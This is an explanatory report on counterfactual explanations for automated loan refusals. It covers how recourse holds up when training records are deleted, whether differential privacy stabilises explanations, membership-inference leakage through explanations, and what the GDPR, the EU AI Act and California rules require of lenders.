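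For our applicant, a promise is better than a safety margin. They can follow the advice that requires less change, at a distance of 4.47, and the lender accepts their score of −0.05. The promise also protects them against new data, new random starting points and anything else that changes the model. The lender takes on the risk instead. This could be serious after a recession, when it might have to make loans that it no longer expects people to repay, which could hurt the borrowers too. A deadline on the promise limits the risk, and combining the promise with ROCERF would mean that the lender rarely had to overrule its model.

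The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as following the advice. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a person who raises their income by changing jobs but shortens their length of employment, which the model also considers. A binding explanation would need to list what must stay the same as well as what must change. Ferrario and Loi note that the original proposal didn't work out such contracts or show how a company could manage them for hundreds of customers. They suggest using previously issued counterfactuals when retraining. This could make the new model more likely to approve them, but if the lender simply labels them as good customers, it is training the model on repayments that nobody has made.

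### Would private training make explanations more stable?

Differential privacy limits how much one record can affect a model, and deletions do less damage when each record has little effect. Pawelczyk and colleagues therefore conjectured that training with differential privacy would make recourse more reliable, but they did not test the idea.

Part of it follows from the definition. Suppose a lender has issued a counterfactual and later retrains with fresh noise, using a procedure that is private at level ε. For k deletions, the limits multiply:

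chance of refusal after k deletions ≤ e^(kε) × chance of refusal after retraining on all the data

If the second probability is 1%, five deletions can raise it to at most 1.65% at ε = 0.1. At ε = 1, the limit is 148 times the original probability, which is useless here because it exceeds 100%.

The inequality limits only the harm that deletions add. The noise itself can also invalidate explanations, because each private retraining produces a somewhat different model even without deletions. To separate the two effects, a test of the conjecture would have to compare private retraining after deletions with private retraining on the full data, and both with ordinary training.

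A lender could protect applicants against the noise by requiring a margin. If it calculated that margin with ROCERF in its present form, the privacy guarantee would no longer cover the explanation, because ROCERF computes its influence terms from the original training records. A fixed margin, such as requiring a score of 0.05 from everyone, would preserve the guarantee if the lender chose it without consulting the records, but some applicants would have to do more than they needed to.

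## Judging what the GDPR and similar laws require

Both AI4LIFE papers start from a common reading of the GDPR, in which a lender must give rejected applicants a useful explanation and remove deleted records from its model. Courts and regulators have since clarified that lenders do have a duty to explain, but that it doesn't extend to providing recourse. It is less settled whether the duty to erase data applies to the model, and in some cases a lender may be able to erase a customer's record without changing the model.

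### The right to an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Articles 13 and 14 require the company to tell people in advance that it makes such decisions and to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 15 entitles them to the same information on request.

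None of these articles contains the word "explanation". Recital 71 lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards people should have, but recitals are introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the regulation and create no duties of their own.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi concluded in 2017 that the GDPR created no right to have a particular decision explained. Legislators had put explanation in the recital but left it out of the safeguards in Article 22. Articles 13 and 14 apply before the company has made a decision, so they can require only a general description of the system, and Article 15 uses the same words. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, such as the right to contest a decision, which a general description often won't do.

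The Court of Justice largely settled the matter in February 2025. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet's only explanation to CK was that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also gave CK a score that indicated very good credit standing, even though its assessment had led to the refusal.

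In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of the result in their case. The main purpose is to let them contest the decision. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure it "actually applied". Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would satisfy this duty. For credit profiles, the Court suggested it could be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result.

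That is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the Court offered it as one acceptable form, not a requirement. The Court also did not require the change to be the nearest or a realistic one. Our lender could tell the applicant that an income of 40 would have been enough, even if they could never earn that much.

A counterfactual may also not be enough on its own. The Court requires an explanation that lets people understand which of their data the company used. Sparse recourse lists only the items that should change, so a lender whose model uses 23 items would have to describe the others separately.

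The requirement to explain the real procedure also affects the technical methods. ROCERF gave our applicant a target of 32.2 for income and 5.6 for debt. The model would have approved those figures, but it would also have approved an income of 32 and a debt of 6, so the lender should disclose the margin and not present the safer target as the minimum. Noise can produce a target that the model would have refused, which makes the explanation false. An explanation based on a simple stand-in for a neural network has a similar weakness, because the lender did not use the stand-in to make the decision.

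The same right applies to credit agencies. In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*, a commentary on the ruling, explains that the scoring would otherwise escape the safeguards in Article 22.

### Past decisions and future promises

The right recognised in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* concerns a decision already made. If a lender tells a refused applicant that its model would have approved an income of 32 and a debt of 6, that remains true of the model even after the lender replaces it. So the lender has not broken its duty to explain the first refusal if deletions later invalidate the recourse. The applicant's complaint is about a second refusal, and they can ask for a new explanation of that decision.

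If the lender wrote, "Reach these figures and we will approve you," however, contract or consumer law might hold it to that offer. The GDPR also requires fairness, which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of national regulators, interprets as excluding misleading uses of personal data in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). A lender that doesn't intend to make a promise should date the explanation, identify the model version and tell the applicant that a later model may decide differently.

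### Explanations that contain other people's data

A lender can't refuse all explanation by claiming that its model is a trade secret or its training data is confidential. If it believes that the required information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give that information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret.

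A lender that refuses thousands of people could hardly send every explanation to a regulator. The Court also wants companies, where possible, to provide information in ways that don't infringe other people's rights. For counterfactuals, this favours search methods that don't copy real customers' records. If one method exposes a past customer's record and another explains the decision equally well without doing so, the lender would struggle to justify using the first.

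### Whether a leak breaks the law

Article 5 of the GDPR requires "appropriate security" for personal data, and the company must be able to show that it complies. Article 32 lists regular testing among its security measures and makes the right level of security depend on the risk to people, the state of the art and the cost of protection. The law therefore doesn't prohibit every statistical trace of a training record. A lender would be more likely to break the law if its explanations let outsiders identify people who had missed payments than if a test for training records barely beat guessing on data that few outsiders hold.

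It also matters who learns that a person's record was in the training data. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to ask a company whether it is processing their data, so an applicant who uses their own explanation to work out that the lender trained on their record has probably learned something they could have asked about. The problem is more serious when another person obtains the explanation, or when someone pools many explanations to identify past customers.

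The model itself may also count as personal data. If it does, the GDPR applies to storing and using the model as well as to the original records. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not cover its operation, but it still covers the applicant data that the lender feeds into it.

In December 2024, responding to a request from the Irish regulator, the EDPB said that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and must be assessed case by case. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting the personal data of anyone in the training data, and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, are both insignificant. The assessment must consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

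The EDPB cites membership inference as an example of what people may be able to infer from a model "in realistic scenarios", and includes it among the attacks that a company could test for. Its opinion sets no maximum AUC or true positive rate, and requires no particular value of ε for differential privacy. A regulator would also consider what else an attacker knows, how much the attack would cost and who has access to the model.

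The results on Adult and Diabetes, where the attack performed close to guessing, would therefore be useful evidence, but they would not prove those models anonymous. They show resistance to one attack that uses explanations, and the EDPB warns in its opinion that withstanding a known attack is evidence only of resistance to that attack. The EDPB also wants regulators to consider direct access to the model. An average across everybody is especially weak evidence, because the standard protects each person.

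The strongest HELOC result, in which the test found about 5% of members at a 1% false positive rate, would make a claim of anonymity harder to defend but wouldn't settle the matter. The tester needed each person's 23 items of financial data, their explanation and thousands of similar records, and a regulator might decide that few outsiders could realistically assemble all that. But a lender couldn't rely entirely on the fact that many flags would be wrong, because the EDPB is also concerned about inaccurate personal data inferred from a model, and a false flag could still harm someone if an employer or landlord believed it.

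Differential privacy provides better evidence because it limits how well any test can detect whether a person's data was used. The EDPB regards such techniques as crucial when regulators assess how a company trained its model. But a lender would still have to show that its ε is low enough to give meaningful protection and that the guarantee covers the explanations as well as the training.

### Whether erasure reaches the model

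Article 17 of the GDPR lets people have their data erased only on one of six grounds. For example, the company may no longer need the data, the person may have withdrawn consent that was the only legal basis for using it, or the company may have processed it unlawfully. There are also exemptions, including one for legal obligations. A bank that must keep repayment records for several years can refuse to erase them during that time. But the exemption covers only necessary processing, so the bank might have to archive the records and leave them out of its next training set.

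Companies often misjudge these conditions. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri, 2026) reports that regulators found 205 violations in the GDPR's first five years, and attributes 41% of violations to errors about whether a request was valid. Companies usually have one month to respond to a request, with up to two more if requests are complex or numerous, according to *Right to be Forgotten in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Finckenberg-Broman and colleagues, 2023).

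The argument for extending erasure to models begins with the GDPR's broad definition of personal data, which covers any information relating to an identifiable person. Training can leave such information "absorbed" in a model's parameters, as the EDPB puts it, even when the model isn't designed to reproduce it. If the information can be recovered by reasonable means, the person it describes can argue that deleting the original record leaves another copy in place. Michael Veale, Reuben Binns and Lilian Edwards suggested in 2018 that models vulnerable to membership inference or reconstruction might themselves count as personal data.

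The case against starts from the wording of Article 17, which covers personal data, not every effect the data once had. The two weights in our lender's model summarise thousands of customers, and it may be impossible to learn anything about a particular customer from them. Withdrawing consent also doesn't make earlier processing unlawful, so a model the lender has already trained doesn't automatically become unlawful. Hamburg's data protection commissioner went further in a 2024 discussion paper, arguing that large language models store no personal data, so people's rights apply to a system's inputs and outputs but not to the model.

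The EDPB's later opinion doesn't support Hamburg's position as a general rule, but it doesn't require retraining after every deletion either. It includes unlearning among the measures that can help a company justify using data on the basis of its legitimate interests. It also lists techniques for removing or suppressing personal data after training among measures that can go "beyond what is required by law", which suggests that not every valid erasure request requires them.

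Regulators have stronger powers when a company used the data unlawfully. According to the EDPB, they can order the company to erase the affected part of the dataset or, if that is impossible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model. They may consider whether retraining would fix the problem.

Authorities outside the EU have already ordered companies to delete models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to delete facial recognition models built with users' photos, and in 2022 it imposed a similar requirement on WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over children's data. In January 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator ordered Alipay to destroy a model that scored Kakao Pay users' ability to pay. The model was built with data that Alipay had received without the users' consent. Several European regulators fined Clearview AI in 2022. Sun and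 colleagues connect those fines to the company's inability to find all the photos of a person who asked for erasure, though the regulators also objected to how the company had collected the photos.

All these cases involved data that the companies had obtained or used unlawfully, so they are weak precedents for a customer who asks a lender to erase a lawfully collected record. The conflict that Krishna and colleagues studied arises only if such a request changes the model. If the model is anonymous, the lender can delete the row and keep both the model and its explanations. If the model still contains recoverable personal data, the lender may need unlearning, which makes ROCERF relevant. If a regulator orders the lender to destroy the whole model, the replacement may differ from the original by far more than the k deletions that ROCERF allows for.

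Lenders that choose to retrain can process several deletion requests together, as long as they meet the deadline for each. But k has to include every deletion expected during the period for which the recourse should last. With five deletions a month and a year for the applicant to follow the advice, k would be 60.

Evidence about leakage also affects whether the duty to erase requires changing the model. A customer can cite a successful membership test to argue that the model contains their data and must change. The lender has a stronger argument for leaving the model unchanged if it is well protected against such tests, and leaving it unchanged would also keep existing explanations valid.

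### The AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

Article 86 of the EU AI Act creates a separate right to explanation for decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, including most systems that assess creditworthiness. Someone significantly and adversely affected by such a decision can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right can apply even when a loan officer makes the final decision, a case that Article 22 of the GDPR may not cover. Article 86 doesn't require recourse, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

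Article 86 awkwardly takes effect before the Act's main high-risk rules. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amended *Article 113* postpones the main high-risk rules, in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, until 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring. The delay does not cover Article 86, which is in Chapter IX and applies from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) confirms that this date still stands.

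However, the right covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk is among those postponed. A lender could therefore argue that nobody can use Article 86 until December 2027. Others could reply that legislators delayed specific sections and could have included Article 86. A cautious lender would treat the right as already in force, especially since the GDPR requires much the same explanation for fully automated refusals.

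The GDPR has not changed, but a second Digital Omnibus proposal would amend it. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, and a narrower definition could put more trained models outside the scope of Article 17.

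### California's rules

California's regulations on automated decisions took effect in January 2026, but companies already using such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the main duties. The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions, such as those about lending, housing and employment. People can ask how the system processed their information and what the outcome was, and in many cases they can opt out. Companies don't have to disclose trade secrets or tell people how to obtain a different result.

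For a bank, the practical effect may be small. The California Consumer Privacy Act exempts personal information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which includes much consumer lending data. Federal credit law separately requires lenders to give the specific reasons for a refusal. A lender could meet that requirement by saying "Your debt is too high" without saying how much the applicant would have to repay.

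California's general right to deletion covers information that a business collected from the person, with exceptions. Since 2025 the law has also stated that personal information can exist in AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". That wording fits a chatbot that outputs someone's address better than a loan model that returns a score, and it doesn't specify whether a business must retrain its model. The state's Delete Act lets people send one deletion request to all registered data brokers, which had to start processing these requests in August 2026. An ordinary lender isn't a data broker merely because it holds its own customers' records.

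### What an organisation should document

| Duty | Technical result that bears on it | What to document |
|---|---|---|
| Explain automated decisions (GDPR Articles 15 and 22; AI Act Article 86) | Search methods can give the same applicant different counterfactuals | Date, model version, data used, search method, any margin or noise, and the role of any human reviewer |
| Protect other people's data in explanations (GDPR Article 15) | Some methods return or copy real training records | Why the lender chose the method, and checks for copied records |
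| Keep training data secure (GDPR Articles 5 and 32) | The distance test beat guessing on HELOC but barely on Adult or Diabetes | Who tested the model, when and how, with results at low false positive rates |
| Justify any claim that the model is anonymous (GDPR Article 5) | Differential privacy limits all membership tests, but only for the steps it covers | The value of ε, the steps it covers, likely attackers and remaining risks |
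| Erase personal data (GDPR Article 17) | ROCERF can protect explanations against up to k deletions under stated conditions | The ground or exemption for each request, whether the model changed and why, total deletions, and explanations still in use |
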